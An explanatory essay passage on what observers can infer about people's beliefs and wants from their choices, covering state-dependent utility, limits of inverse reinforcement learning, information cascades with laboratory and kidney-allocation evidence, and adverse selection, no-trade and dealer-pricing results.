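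Bets can mislead for the same reason. In a letter to Savage, the game theorist Robert Aumann described Mr Smith, whose wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, imagines that Smith is a surgeon and that his wife wants his opinion, so a decision theorist offers him bets on the outcome. Suppose he thinks success and failure are equally likely, but money would be worth half as much to him if she died. He will bet as if success were twice as likely as failure, and the theorist will report a 2/3 probability of success. Baccelli also describes an election expert who expects a candidate to win but is so opposed to him that she wouldn't care about money if he won. She would pay nothing for a bet on him, as if she thought he had no chance.

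Some forms of state-dependent utility do show up in choices. Suppose Smith thinks his wife has an even chance of surviving, and her death would make him more cautious, so that a prize of x would be worth √x to him instead of x. He can bet either on her death or on an event that has a probability of 1/10 and can happen only if she survives. With a prize of 100, he would rather bet on the event (an expected utility of 10 against 5). With a prize of 9, he would rather bet on her death (1.5 against 0.9). His probabilities can't depend on the size of the prize, so the theorist can tell that something is wrong. If her death simply halved the value of money, his bets would contain no such inconsistency.

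### Offering the actor other choices

The economist Jacques Drèze argued in 1961 that an observer can learn more from actors who can influence the state. Suppose a barrier would lower the probability of a flood by 0.005. Without insurance, the pessimistic household would pay up to 50 for the barrier and the attached household up to 100, which shows how much each minds a flood. But the newcomer can infer this only if he knows how much each household thinks the barrier helps, which is also a belief.

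*State-dependent utility and decision theory*, a later statement of Drèze's approach, doesn't take that belief as given. It treats the actor as choosing from a set of possible probabilities through efforts the observer doesn't see. The actor's choices reveal the whole set if the actor can shift the probabilities in every direction, and only part of it otherwise. They don't reveal the probabilities of states the actor can't influence, such as tomorrow's weather.

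*On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, 1983) adds the actor's preferences under hypothetical probabilities to observed choices. The newcomer could ask what the household would pay for insurance if it knew the risk was 0.015. Dividing the answer by 0.015 gives the harm, and dividing 200 by the harm gives the household's actual belief.

| What the household is offered | Most the pessimistic household would pay | Most the attached household would pay |
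|---|---|---|
| Full insurance | 200 | 200 |
| Insurance for half the harm | 100 | 100 |
| Full insurance, if it knew the risk was 0.015 | 150 | 300 |
| A barrier that lowers the risk by 0.005, without insurance | 50 | 100 |

*On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000) reports that the 1983 system's answer may not be unique, because it depends on an arbitrary choice of hypothetical probabilities. A related system by Karni and Schmeidler guarantees a unique answer. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) generalises that related system, using preferences over lotteries whose prizes include the state, such as "a flood and 500".

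Nobody can choose between such lotteries, so the observer has to rely on what people say they would prefer. Baccelli argued in 2015 that any complete solution must go beyond actual choices in this way. But by 2019 Baccelli had found that, under some assumptions, choices can identify the beliefs of people who depart from expected utility, even when those people have no influence over the state.

### When the actor may also make mistakes

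So far the actor has always done what was best given her beliefs and wants. If she can also make mistakes, the observer has to separate what she wants from how well she pursues it. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an actor by a reward function and a planner. The reward function scores how much she wants each action in each situation. The planner, which includes all her biases and limitations, turns the reward function into a policy, which specifies what she does in every situation. They assume the observer already knows the policy perfectly.

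Any reward function is provably compatible with any policy, because some planner produces that policy whatever the reward function is.

A colleague who carries an umbrella whenever it rains, and never when it is dry, may be a rational planner who wants to do exactly that. She may be an anti-rational planner who wants the opposite and always does what she wants least. Or she may want nothing and carry an umbrella in the rain regardless. These explanations all predict the same behaviour, so further observation can't distinguish them. Any other explanation of her behaviour also has an equivalent in which her wants are reversed and her planner pursues the opposite of whatever wants it is given.

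Preferring the simplest explanation, a principle known as Occam's razor, doesn't solve this problem. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Since a planner and a reward function together generate the policy, their program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone. A programmer can start with that policy program and add only an instruction to ignore rewards to get the colleague who wants nothing, or an instruction to reward whatever the policy does to get the rational colleague who wants exactly what she does. Both explanations are therefore about as short as any explanation can be, and reversing one adds little more than two minus signs.

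The explanation we would accept is probably longer. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A program that separates wants from errors has to specify the size of every such bias, and people disagree about what counts as an error. Mindermann and Armstrong offer this part of the argument as a conjecture. Their results also require a reasonable programming language, because someone could design a language in which the true explanation is a single character, though only if they already knew that explanation.

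People often agree about what someone else wants and when that person has made a mistake. Mindermann and Armstrong infer that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that these assumptions could not have come from observation or a preference for simplicity. An observer can therefore make progress by adding assumptions, but must justify them on other grounds.

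### What each remedy buys

The most direct remedy is to ask people what they believe. Charles Manski's *Measuring Expectations* (2004) argues that many combinations of preferences and expectations can fit the same choices, so economists should ask people for their probabilities instead of assuming them. If the household honestly answers 0.01 or 0.02, the newcomer knows what it believes about the river.

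However, the household's choices can't confirm its answer, because any probability above zero fits a limit of 200 if the harm is 200 divided by that probability. Paying the household for accuracy turns the question into a bet, so the answer again depends on what money would be worth to it after a flood. Asking also doesn't work with animals and is risky with enemies.

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's goals from its behaviour, have studied what can be learned under other assumptions. In their models, each action has a reward and leads to new situations with certain probabilities. A discount factor sets how much of its value a reward keeps for each step of delay. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares the number of unknowns with the data. With ten situations and three actions, behaviour supplies 20 independent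 numbers, but the rewards, the discount factor and the actor's beliefs about consequences involve roughly 300.

Even an observer who knows the actor's beliefs and discount factor can't fully determine her wants. Suppose that her discount factor is 0.95. Pay her 950 for entering a café and charge her 1,000 when she leaves at the next step. When she enters, the coming charge is worth 950 to her, so the payments cancel and she behaves as before. More generally, her behaviour stays the same if we assign any number h to each situation and change her rewards as follows:

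new reward = old reward + discount factor × average h of the next situation − h of the current situation

An observer can expose such payments by watching her in **varied environments**. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues (2021) that behavior in two environments determines the rewards up to a constant if actions have sufficiently different consequences in each. The proof assumes that the observer knows those consequences and that the actor follows a form of the softmax rule. Without an assumption about how the actor chooses, more environments don't help, because a rational actor and an anti-rational one with the opposite wants behave identically in all of them.

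The assumption of a **shared prior** limits what the actor can believe. In its strong form, which economists call rational expectations, the actor's probabilities match the real frequencies, so an economist can measure the frequencies and work out what people want. This doesn't help the newcomer, who would first need to know how often the river floods. Milch and Koller assumed a weaker form, a common prior, in their model of the anthrax vaccine. It rules out a household that is pessimistic for no reason, but the newcomer still wouldn't know how much his neighbours would mind a flood.

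An observer can learn more about the world by assuming he knows what the actor wants. Rawat and Rust describe work by Anderson and colleagues (2025) on professional tennis players, who plausibly value winning a game at 1 and losing it at 0. With some restrictions on the form of the players' beliefs, an observer can infer from where they serve how they think each direction affects their chances.

The observer can also assume that the actor makes particular errors. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out what follows when this assumption is right and when it is wrong. If the actor follows the softmax rule, the remaining ambiguity is harmless as long as the environment stays the same, because the inferred rewards rank all policies in the same order as her true rewards. If she always chooses the best action, the observer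 can recover which policies are best but usually not how she ranks the others. In both cases, the inferred rewards may fail to identify her best policies in a new environment.

Some mistakes about the actor matter little. An observer who misjudges how reliably a softmax actor chooses still infers her ranking correctly. An observer who wrongly assumes that she follows the softmax rule still identifies the best policies, as long as she takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often.

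Small mistakes about the discount factor or the consequences of actions can be much worse. In the café example, an observer who uses a discount factor of 0.94 values the coming charge of 1,000 at 940, so entering the café seems to earn the actor 10. That could outweigh everything she really wants. Skalse and Abate measure errors on a scale where 0 means the same ranking of policies and 1 means the reverse. They show that even the slightest mistake about the discount factor rules out any guarantee better than 0.5.

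These are worst cases, and a sensible method might avoid inferring such strange payments. Skalse and Abate also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021), in which wrong models of human biases led to large errors that shrank as the models improved.

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) reaches a similar result for people who compare options without full attention. Someone who picks A over B 73 percent of the time may prefer A, or may prefer B but pick A by default. If the observer knows nothing about defaults or attention, any preferences fit the data. If the observer can assume that defaults play no part, the choices show which option in each pair the person prefers, but not how strongly, because a weak preference with close attention can produce the same choices as a strong preference with little attention.

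### Predicting the actor without learning the state

Someone who only wants to predict the actor may not have to resolve these ambiguities. The observer in Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem can predict everything the actor will do without knowing what she wants. Krishnamurthy describes another case, Afriat's theorem, about shoppers on a limited budget. A shopper who buys one basket when she could have afforded another shows that she likes the one she bought at least as much as the other. If these comparisons never contradict one another, many utility functions fit all her purchases. The observer can't tell which function is hers, but can use all of them together to predict what she will buy at new prices.

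Such predictions fail when the explanations imply different responses to a change. The newcomer can predict how his neighbours will respond to any new premium. But if they read a new survey that puts the risk at 0.015, a pessimistic household will lower its limit from 200 to 150, whereas an attached one will raise it to 300. Rawat and Rust report that in inverse reinforcement learning, too, only some predictions about new conditions are the same for every reward function that fits the data.

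Predictions can fail even when the observer knows what the actor wants and the actor always does what it thinks best. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. Treatment A works for 60 percent of patients and treatment B for 40 percent, and the AI knows this. The patients then start taking a second drug that improves everyone's blood pressure. In one model of the disease that fits all the earlier data, A now works for 80 percent and B for 20 percent. In another, A works for 40 percent and B for 80 percent.

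The AI's behaviour so far doesn't show which model it uses, because it has never had to act on what would happen if patients with poor blood pressure had good blood pressure instead. Bellot and colleagues derive a test for whether an observer can rule out any of the AI's options in the new conditions. Ruling out an option is generally easier if those conditions were already common in the old data, but in this example the observer can't rule out either treatment.

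To infer the state from an action, an observer needs to know how probable the action is in each state. A record of the actor's past choices and the states in which she made them can supply these probabilities directly. Someone who has seen a colleague carry an umbrella on wet days and leave it behind on dry ones can infer rain from her umbrella, whether she is rational, anti-rational or indifferent. The newcomer has no such record. He knows exactly what his neighbours will pay, but not what they would have paid if the survey had found a different risk.

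He could still learn from a change in their limit. If it rises from 200 to 300 and they would mind a flood as much as before, they must think a flood has become 50% more likely. Their new estimate of the probability is 0.03 if they are pessimistic and 0.015 if they are attached.

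## Learning from a line of people who watched each other

The newcomer to the riverside street learned little about the river from one household's flood insurance, so he might count the insured households. If there are twenty and each decided on its own evidence, every policy adds some evidence about the river. But if the later households bought insurance because the earlier ones had, the twenty policies may reflect only two households' evidence.

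An information cascade is a run of choices in which each person rationally ignores their own information, so their choice reveals none of it to others. Economists introduced the idea in the early 1990s, and *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) surveys the theory that has grown from it. Although the people in the basic model all want the same thing and reason without error, an observer who knows this learns very little from them.

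### How two choices start a cascade

Suppose the street is either flood-prone or safe, with equal probability. Every household wants to insure if it is flood-prone and go without if it is safe, and minds the two mistakes equally. Each has a private piece of evidence, called a signal, which is right 70 percent of the time. Given the true state of the street, the signals are independent. The households decide in turn, and each sees what the earlier ones chose but not their signals. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the household tosses a coin.

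Ann decides first, using only her own signal. If she buys insurance, everyone can tell that her signal pointed to floods, and the probability that the street is flood-prone rises from 0.5 to 0.7.

Bob has seen Ann insure. If his signal also points to floods, he insures. If it points to safety, it cancels hers and he tosses a coin. He therefore insures with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85 if the street is flood-prone, and 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65 if it is safe. The likelihood ratio for his choice is only 1.31, compared with 2.33 for Ann's. Multiplying the two gives odds of 3.05 to 1, so after two purchases the probability of a flood-prone street is about 75 percent.

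Carol comes third. If her signal points to safety, it divides the odds by 2.33 and leaves them at 1.31 to 1, or about 57 percent, so she still insures. Because she would insure whichever way her signal pointed, her choice has a likelihood ratio of 1 and adds nothing to what the others know. Dan and everyone after him face the same decision. If the newcomer finds that a hundred households all insured in turn, he should be 75 percent sure that the street is flood-prone, the same as after two.

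If Ann and Bob choose differently, the others can infer that their signals conflicted, and Carol chooses as if she were first. A cascade begins as soon as one choice leads the other by two. The first two households choose differently 21 percent of the time, so 79 percent of cascades begin with the third household and about 96 percent have begun by the fifth.

### How often the crowd is wrong

The same numbers determine the chance that the street settles on the wrong choice. The first two households both choose correctly with probability 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.595, and both choose wrongly with probability 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.195. Otherwise they split and the process starts again. The chance of a wrong cascade is therefore 0.195/(0.595 + 0.195), or about 25 percent. A household that ignored its neighbours would be wrong 30 percent of the time, so watching a crowd of any size prevents only about one mistake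 in six.

Households would do far better if they could see one another's signals. Following the majority of three signals leads to the wrong choice 22 percent of the time, a lower error rate than in an endless line of households who see only choices. With 11 signals the figure is 8 percent, and with 25 it is less than 2 percent. Households would still end up making the same choice, but it would almost always be the right one. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that a crowd in a cascade gets less than half of the possible gain from pooling its evidence, however accurate the signals are. At 70 percent accuracy, it gets about 18 percent of the gain.

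The order of the signals also matters. If the first two point to floods and the next two to safety, everyone buys insurance, but if the same four signals arrive in the opposite order, nobody does.

Better information early on can make a group more likely to be wrong. Suppose Ann's signal is right 71 percent of the time and everyone knows it. Bob and everyone after him now copy her regardless of their own signals, so people on the street end up choosing wrong 29 percent of the time instead of 25. A public report with the same accuracy has the same effect if it comes out before anyone decides. According to the Talmud, judges in the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted from most junior to most senior, which kept the junior judges from just following the senior ones.

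Slight overconfidence can make the street less likely to settle on the wrong choice. If people in Bob's position slightly overrate their own signals, they follow them instead of tossing a coin, so their choices reveal what they know. The street then settles on the wrong choice 0.09/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 16 percent, of the time instead of 25 percent. The error rate therefore depends on how people break ties, but in both cases the rest of the street follows a few early households.

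### What prevents or breaks a cascade

A cascade lasts as long as the odds from earlier choices outweigh the strongest signal anyone might have. In the example, those odds stay at 3.05 to 1, while a household's own signal can shift them by a factor of only 2.33. A slightly better-informed latecomer can therefore break the cascade. For example, someone whose signal is right 90 percent of the time and points to safety should go without insurance, no matter how many neighbours have bought it.

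New public information can have the same effect. Suppose the council reports that the street is safe, and its reports are right 70 percent of the time. The odds of flooding fall to 1.31 to 1. A household will now buy insurance only if its own signal points to floods, so choices become informative again. The report would work equally well after two purchases or a thousand, because the other 998 added no evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues call such cascades fragile, and suggest that this may be why some fashions and medical treatments collapse abruptly.

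Cascades never start if signals can be arbitrarily strong. Suppose a signal is a number s between 0 and 1, and its likelihood ratio for floods is s/(1 − s). Most signals are weak, but a signal of 0.99 has a ratio of 99, and the ratio grows without limit as s approaches 1. However long the run of purchases, someone might still have an opposing signal that outweighs it, so each further purchase is weak evidence that the buyer did not have such a signal. Smith and Sørensen proved in 2000 that the crowd is certain to learn the state in the long run if signals are unbounded, and that it may fail if they are not.

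A refusal after a long run of purchases is then strong evidence against buying, because the person who refused must have had a signal that outweighed the whole run. The next person should therefore lean towards refusing too.

The crowd may take a very long time to stop making mistakes, though. As a run of purchases grows, breaking it takes a stronger signal, so each new purchase reveals less. For some kinds of unbounded signal, the average wait until the mistakes stop is infinite. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that no data could distinguish signals that are extremely strong but extremely rare from signals that don't exist. And if getting a signal takes even a little money or effort, people eventually stop getting one.

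Finer-grained choices can also keep information flowing. Suppose households can insure any fraction of the value of their homes. The ideal is full cover on a flood-prone street and none on a safe one, and the loss is the square of the distance from the ideal. The best fraction is then equal to the probability of floods, so each household's cover reveals exactly what it believes. Nobody's signal disappears. (Market prices that adjust after every trade can also keep people acting on their own information, as the next section explains.)

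However, adding one option can do harm. If households can choose no cover, half cover or full cover, Ann takes half cover whatever her signal, because its expected loss is 0.25, compared with 0.3 for following the signal. Others learn nothing from her choice, so everyone after her also takes half cover. With five evenly spaced options instead of three, the typical error (the square root of the average squared distance from the ideal) falls from 0.5 to less than 0.2. When signals are right only 51 percent of the time, even 49 options are no better than three.

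### Counting the same evidence many times

Everyone in the model so far understands that a copied choice adds no evidence. Someone who doesn't understand this may treat ten purchases as ten independent signals, which would give odds of about 4,800 to 1 instead of 3 to 1. Economists call this naive herding. With only two options, a naive person in a cascade makes the same choice as a rational one, but is much more confident in it and so less likely to switch when the council's report comes out.

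When people have finer-grained choices, naive herding can lead a crowd to the wrong conclusion where rational people would have learned the truth. Suppose each signal of floods counts as +1 and each signal of safety as −1. If households can buy any amount of cover, each one's choice reveals the total it has reached. Ann's total is her own signal, and Bob's is hers plus his. Carol should add only her own signal to Bob's total. If she naively adds Ann's total as well, she counts Ann's signal twice. If everyone after her also adds up all the earlier totals, the fourth household counts Ann's signal four times, and the tenth counts it 256 times.

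At that point Ann's signal has as much weight as the other nine combined. The tenth household will follow it unless the other nine signals all contradict it, which produces a tie. Ten households therefore do almost no better than Ann alone, who is wrong 30 percent of the time, but each is typically more confident than the one before.

The economists Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin showed that avoiding this mistake often requires people to move away from some of the choices they see. Suppose Bob and Dan decide at the same time, having seen only Ann, and Carol then sees all three. Ann's total is 1, and Bob and Dan each reach 2. Adding all three totals gives 5, or odds of 69 to 1, but this counts Ann's signal three times. Carol should add Bob's total to Dan's and subtract Ann's, which gives 3, or odds of about 13 to 1. If Ann had bought less cover and Bob and Dan had still bought as much as they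 did, Carol should have been more worried about floods, because Bob and Dan would have needed stronger evidence of their own.

### What people do in the laboratory

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested the basic model with two urns, each equally likely to be used. Each participant saw a private draw from the urn in use and then publicly guessed which urn it was, knowing all earlier guesses. Participants earned money for correct guesses. When the early guesses made a cascade rational, one usually formed.

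This shows that people sometimes follow others against their own evidence, but not whether they do so often enough. To test this, Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, combined data from 13 such experiments. He estimated how often a signal was wrong from cases where many participants had seen the same earlier guesses and the same signal. Participants should have contradicted their signal whenever the odds that it was wrong were better than 1 to 1, but on average they did so only when the odds were better than 2 to 1. By that standard, Carol would have followed her own signal, because the odds that it was wrong were only 1.31 to 1.

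Participants followed others only 44 percent of the time when doing so was the better choice. In a 2008 working paper, Weizsäcker estimated that they earned 53 percent of the possible payoffs in such situations, barely more than they would have earned by choosing at random.

Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in a comment on *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, found a flaw in this method. Participants knew how likely each urn was and how accurate their signals were, but Weizsäcker estimated these quantities from the draws that occurred. Some situations came up only a few times, so chance could distort the estimates badly. In four of the experimental treatments, the estimates implied that the first person in line should contradict their own signal, which can never be right.

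To show how much this matters, Ziegelmeyer and colleagues calculated the choices of hypothetical players who understood the game and rarely made mistakes. When following others was the better choice, these players chose correctly 88 percent of the time, but Weizsäcker's method estimated the figure at 61 percent, which made competent players look biased.

They then used the true probabilities to reanalyse 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people, about 95 percent of which were also in Weizsäcker's data.

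| | Weizsäcker | Ziegelmeyer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choices when following others paid | 44% | 60% |
| Chance that their own signal was wrong at which half of participants contradicted it | 68% | 61% |
| Same, as odds | about 2.1 to 1 | about 1.6 to 1 |

According to the corrected figures, participants earned 87 percent of what they could have when following others was best, and 93 percent when following their own signals was best. These percentages are much higher than the share of correct choices because many mistakes came when the odds were close, so the wrong choice won nearly as often as the right one. People learn from others much better than the original figures suggested, but they still rely on their own signals more than they should, and the reanalysis also rejects the hypothesis that they judge the odds correctly.

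Neither analysis provides much information about long runs of copied choices. In *Fragility of Information Cascades*, Koessler, Ziegelmeyer and colleagues (2008) tested such runs with 96 students in Strasbourg. In each round, nine participants guessed in turn which of two urns was in use, with signals that were right two-thirds of the time. Others watched these guesses and then made their own, using signals that were right four-fifths of the time. If the first group behaved as the theory predicts, the better-informed participants should always have followed their own signals, however many people had guessed otherwise.

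Participants followed their own signals in only about a third of the 107 cases in which those signals contradicted a cascade. When the lead was two guesses, 65 percent followed their own signals, but when it was four or more, fewer than one in six did. The cascades were much less fragile than the theory predicts.

In half of the sessions, Koessler and colleagues also paid participants to report their beliefs accurately. According to the theory, beliefs should stop changing once a cascade begins, but participants grew more confident with every matching guess. Their confidence rose almost as fast as it would have if everyone had been following their own signals.

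Some increase was justified, because real people don't always join a cascade when they should. When one option was ahead by two guesses, 64 percent of participants in the first group whose signals pointed the other way followed the crowd, and the rest followed their signals. The next matching guess was therefore a little informative. Its probability was 2/3 + 1/3 × 0.64 = 0.88 if the crowd was right and 1/3 + 2/3 × 0.64 = 0.76 if it was wrong, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.16, compared with 2 for an independent guess. As the lead grew, more people followed the crowd and each matching guess became even less informative.

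Later experiments measured how much people lose by following long runs. In *Do We Follow Private Information when We Should?* (March, Krügel and Ziegelmeyer, 2012), participants whose own choices stayed private watched a line of others make predictions. Some relied too much on their own signals and others on the crowd, but relying too much on the crowd led to much larger losses. Participants made the best choice 77 percent of the time when they watched people, and 84 percent when they watched computers, whose behaviour was easier to predict. *Excessive Herding in the Laboratory* (2018) found that people with strong signals lost so much by following a handful of contrary choices that they would have done better without seeing those choices.

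Together, the experiments suggest that people give too little weight to the first one or two choices and too much to long runs. We would expect this from someone who trusts each choice less than their own signal but keeps counting each new choice as evidence.

### Kidneys that other patients have refused

Outside the laboratory, researchers rarely know what each person saw others do before choosing. The American system for allocating kidneys from dead donors is an exception. It offers each kidney to compatible patients one at a time, in an order set by published rules, until someone accepts. A patient who receives an offer therefore knows that everyone ahead in the queue has refused, but not why. More than 10 percent of these kidneys are discarded after repeated refusals, even though many people who need a kidney cannot get one.

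Zhang (2009), in *The Sound of Silence*, studied 9,384 decisions by 338 patients in one large Texas region, using data from reports published in 2001 and 2002. Patients accepted only 2.9 percent of kidney offers. Every kidney in the sample was eventually accepted, on average by the 34th patient in the queue.

Fifty-eight pairs of kidneys each came from a single donor, so the two kidneys in a pair had the same recorded medical characteristics. On average, the 30th patient accepted the kidney that went earlier, and the 45th accepted the one that went later. Zhang treats this gap as initial evidence that refusals lead to more refusals, but sorting each pair into earlier and later would produce a gap even if patients had chosen at random.

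Better evidence comes from comparing similar patients who were offered similar kidneys. Each earlier refusal lowered the odds of acceptance by about 1.4 percent, so thirty refusals lowered them by about a third. This could happen without learning if every patient could see a defect missing from the records. Zhang compared a model in which patients share such information with one in which each patient has a private signal, such as a doctor's opinion, and learns from earlier refusals. The model with learning fitted the data significantly better.

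The comparison depends on the assumed distributions of quality and signals. It also assumes that each refusal is based on a separate signal. Doctors sometimes decide for their patients, and if one doctor refused a kidney for several of them, those refusals would reflect a single opinion.

In Zhang's model, how strongly a refusal suggests a bad kidney depends on who refused. Nearly 11 percent of patients at the head of the queue have a perfect tissue match with the donor, compared with 0.35 percent of all patients. If someone turns down a kidney that matches perfectly, something is probably wrong with it. The next dozen or so patients have usually waited a long time and will soon get other offers, so they can hold out for an ideal kidney, and their refusals are weak evidence of a problem. Refusals by less choosy patients further back are stronger evidence. Eventually, though, so many people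 are refusing because others did that each new refusal is again weaker evidence.

Zhang then simulated 10,000 kidneys and compared patients' decisions with those they would have made if they had known each kidney's true quality.

| What each patient knows | Decisions that match full knowledge | Wrong refusals | Wrong acceptances | Total expected benefit to patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own signal only | 88.2% | 3.9% | 7.9% | 64.9 |
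| Own signal and earlier refusals | 89.1% | 10.1% | 0.8% | 88.6 |
| Own signal and all earlier patients' signals | 97.3% | 1.3% | 1.4% | 102.2 |

With full knowledge of quality, the total benefit would be 102.6, so sharing the signals would achieve nearly all of it. Zhang suggests letting patients tell those behind them why they refused, if confidentiality rules permit. Later patients would then no longer mistake a refusal over a poor tissue match or a badly timed offer for evidence that the kidney is bad.

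The system could also offer each kidney to a batch of patients at once, so that nobody could learn from anyone else's refusal. Patients would accept more kidneys, including many bad ones. In the simulations, patients who ignore earlier refusals don't consider that good kidneys rarely get far down the queue, and they end up worse off than patients who are put off too easily by them.

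## What an offer, a bet or a price reveals

An offer can be evidence, as other patients' refusals were for those in the kidney queue. A neighbour who wants to sell you his car knows how it runs, and you don't. His willingness to sell at your price suggests that the car isn't worth more than that to him.

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) builds a theory of markets on this point. A new car may be good or bad (Americans call a bad one a lemon), and the owner finds out which by driving it. Buyers can't tell good used cars from bad ones, so both kinds sell at the same price. That price is too low for owners of good cars, who keep them, so most of the used cars on offer are lemons. This is adverse selection, the tendency for a deal to attract people whose willingness to make it is bad news for the other side.

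The whole market can disappear when quality comes in many grades. In a dollar version of Akerlof's example, cars are worth anywhere from $0 to $2,000 to their owners, with all values equally likely, and 50% more to buyers. If nobody knew which cars were good, the average car would be worth $1,000 to its owner and $1,500 to a buyer, and every car could sell at a price in between.

Now suppose the owners know how good their cars are. If buyers offer $1,500, only people whose cars are worth less than that to them will sell. Those cars are worth an average of $750 to their owners and $1,125 to buyers. If buyers cut their offer to $1,125, the owners of the best remaining cars withdraw, and the average car on sale is worth only $844 to a buyer. Each further cut makes more owners of good cars withdraw, and buyers lose money on average at any price above zero.

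Insurers have the same problem, since a household that asks for flood cover may know that its cellar floods. Akerlof's own example is medical insurance for people over 65. As the premium rises, healthier people drop out, which leaves the insurer with riskier customers and a reason to raise the premium again. In a 1956 American survey, 63 percent of people aged 45 to 54 had hospital insurance, compared with 31 percent of those over 65. Some of that difference may have had another cause, because the most common policies were group policies, which mostly covered people healthy enough to work.

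Sellers can reassure buyers with guarantees and brand names. The next section explains when such signals are believable.

### The takeover problem

In 1985 William Samuelson and Max Bazerman turned Akerlof's example into a problem for a single buyer, which Thaler reprints in *The Winner's Curse* (1988). You want to buy an oil company that is waiting for the results of an exploration project. Depending on those results, a share is worth between 0 and 100 to the current owners, with all values equally likely. Under your management it would be worth 50% more. You must bid now, but the owners will know the results when they answer, and they will accept any bid at or above the company's value to them.

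A bidder who offers 60 for the share loses 15 on average, because the owners accept only if the share is worth 60 or less to them. In those cases it is worth an average of 30 to the owners and 45 to the bidder. Most people expect the bid to earn about 15 because they use the share's average value across all cases, which is 50 to the owners and 75 to the bidder.

The same happens at every price. If the owners accept a bid of b, the share is worth b/2 on average to them and 0.75b to you, so you lose a quarter of your bid on average. The best bid is zero, even though the company is always worth more to you than to its owners. Bidding can be profitable only if the company is worth more than twice as much to you as to them. If it were worth two and a half times as much, you could bid 100, which the owners would always accept, and gain 25 on average.

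The difficulty is that you have to learn from the owners' acceptance before they have given it.

### When two people both want to bet

The buyer of the oil company has no private information, but when both sides have some, each must learn from the other's willingness to deal. Suppose a referee hides a card that is equally likely to be a 1, a 2 or a 3. He tells Ruth whether it is a 1 and Sam whether it is a 3, and both know he has done this. They consider a bet in which Sam pays Ruth 1 if the card is a 1, Ruth pays Sam 3 if it is a 2, and Sam pays Ruth 5 if it is a 3.

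Say the card is a 2. Ruth knows that it is a 2 or a 3, so she expects to gain (5 − 3)/2 = 1. Sam knows that it is a 1 or a 2, so he expects to gain (3 − 1)/2 = 1. Both want to bet, although the bet is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss.

Ruth should consider when Sam would accept. If the card were a 3, he would know it and refuse. So if he accepts, she can infer that the card is a 2 and that she would lose 3. She should bet only if she knows the card is a 1. But Sam can work this out too, and he would then lose 1 whenever she accepted, so if both think it through, they never bet.

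Robert Aumann proved a general result of this kind, the agreement theorem, in 1976. Suppose two people start with the same prior and update by Bayes' rule on different private information. If their posteriors for some event are common knowledge, those posteriors must be equal. Something is common knowledge if both people know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. When the card is a 2, Ruth thinks the probability of a 3 is 1/2 and Sam thinks it is 0. Their probabilities can differ only until Sam tells Ruth his, because she then knows the card isn't a 3.

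People can agree without having pooled what they know. Suppose two people each see a different coin land and are asked whether the coins match. Each gives this a probability of 1/2 and learns nothing from hearing the other's answer. They agree, though they could settle the question by telling each other what they saw.

Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey applied similar reasoning to markets in 1982 and showed that private information alone can't give rational people a reason to trade with each other. Their no-trade theorem assumes that people share a prior, don't like risk for its own sake, and have already made every trade that could benefit them all. Suppose they then receive private information. If it is common knowledge that everyone is willing to make some further trade, nobody can expect to gain from it, and if they strictly dislike risk, they won't trade at all.

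Real people trade constantly, so some of these assumptions must fail. A farmer sells her crop in advance because she can't afford a bad harvest, and a family sells its car because it is moving abroad. Other people trade because they start with different priors, enjoy gambling, or don't notice what the other side's willingness to trade implies.

An offer is less alarming when the seller may have an innocent reason for selling. Suppose half of the car owners in Akerlof's example are moving abroad and will sell at any price, and buyers can't tell who they are. Buyers now break even at about $1,290. The average car on sale at that price is worth $861 to its owner and half as much again to the buyer. Some owners who know their cars are bad still sell, but the people moving abroad bring enough good cars to keep the market going.

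### How a dealer prices the inference

Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom showed in 1985 how a dealer can trade with strangers who may know more than he does. The dealer announces a price at which he will sell, called the ask, and a lower price at which he will buy, called the bid, and he trades with anyone who comes.

Suppose an asset is worth either 100 or 200, with equal probability. Twenty percent of traders know which, and they buy if it is worth 200 and sell if it is worth 100. The rest buy or sell at random. If the asset is worth 200, the chance that the next trader buys is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. If it is worth 100, the chance is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. A purchase therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and raises the probability of the higher value to 0.6 and the asset's expected value to 160. A sale lowers them to 0.4 and 140.

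If competition with other dealers keeps the dealer's profit at zero, he asks 160 and bids 140. Each price already includes what he will learn if someone takes it. Informed traders gain 40 per trade and uninformed traders lose 10 on average. Since there are four uninformed traders for every informed one, the dealer breaks even.

| Share of traders who know the value | Dealer's bid | Dealer's ask |
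|---|---|---|
| None | 150 | 150 |
| 20 percent | 140 | 160 |
| 50 percent | 125 | 175 |
| All | 100 | 200 |

The last row is a simple example of the no-trade theorem. When every potential trader is informed, the dealer protects himself by setting prices at which nobody can gain by trading.

The dealer also learns from each trade. After one customer buys, he raises the ask to 169 and the bid to 150. If the asset is worth 200, customers buy in six trades out of ten, so his prices gradually approach 200.

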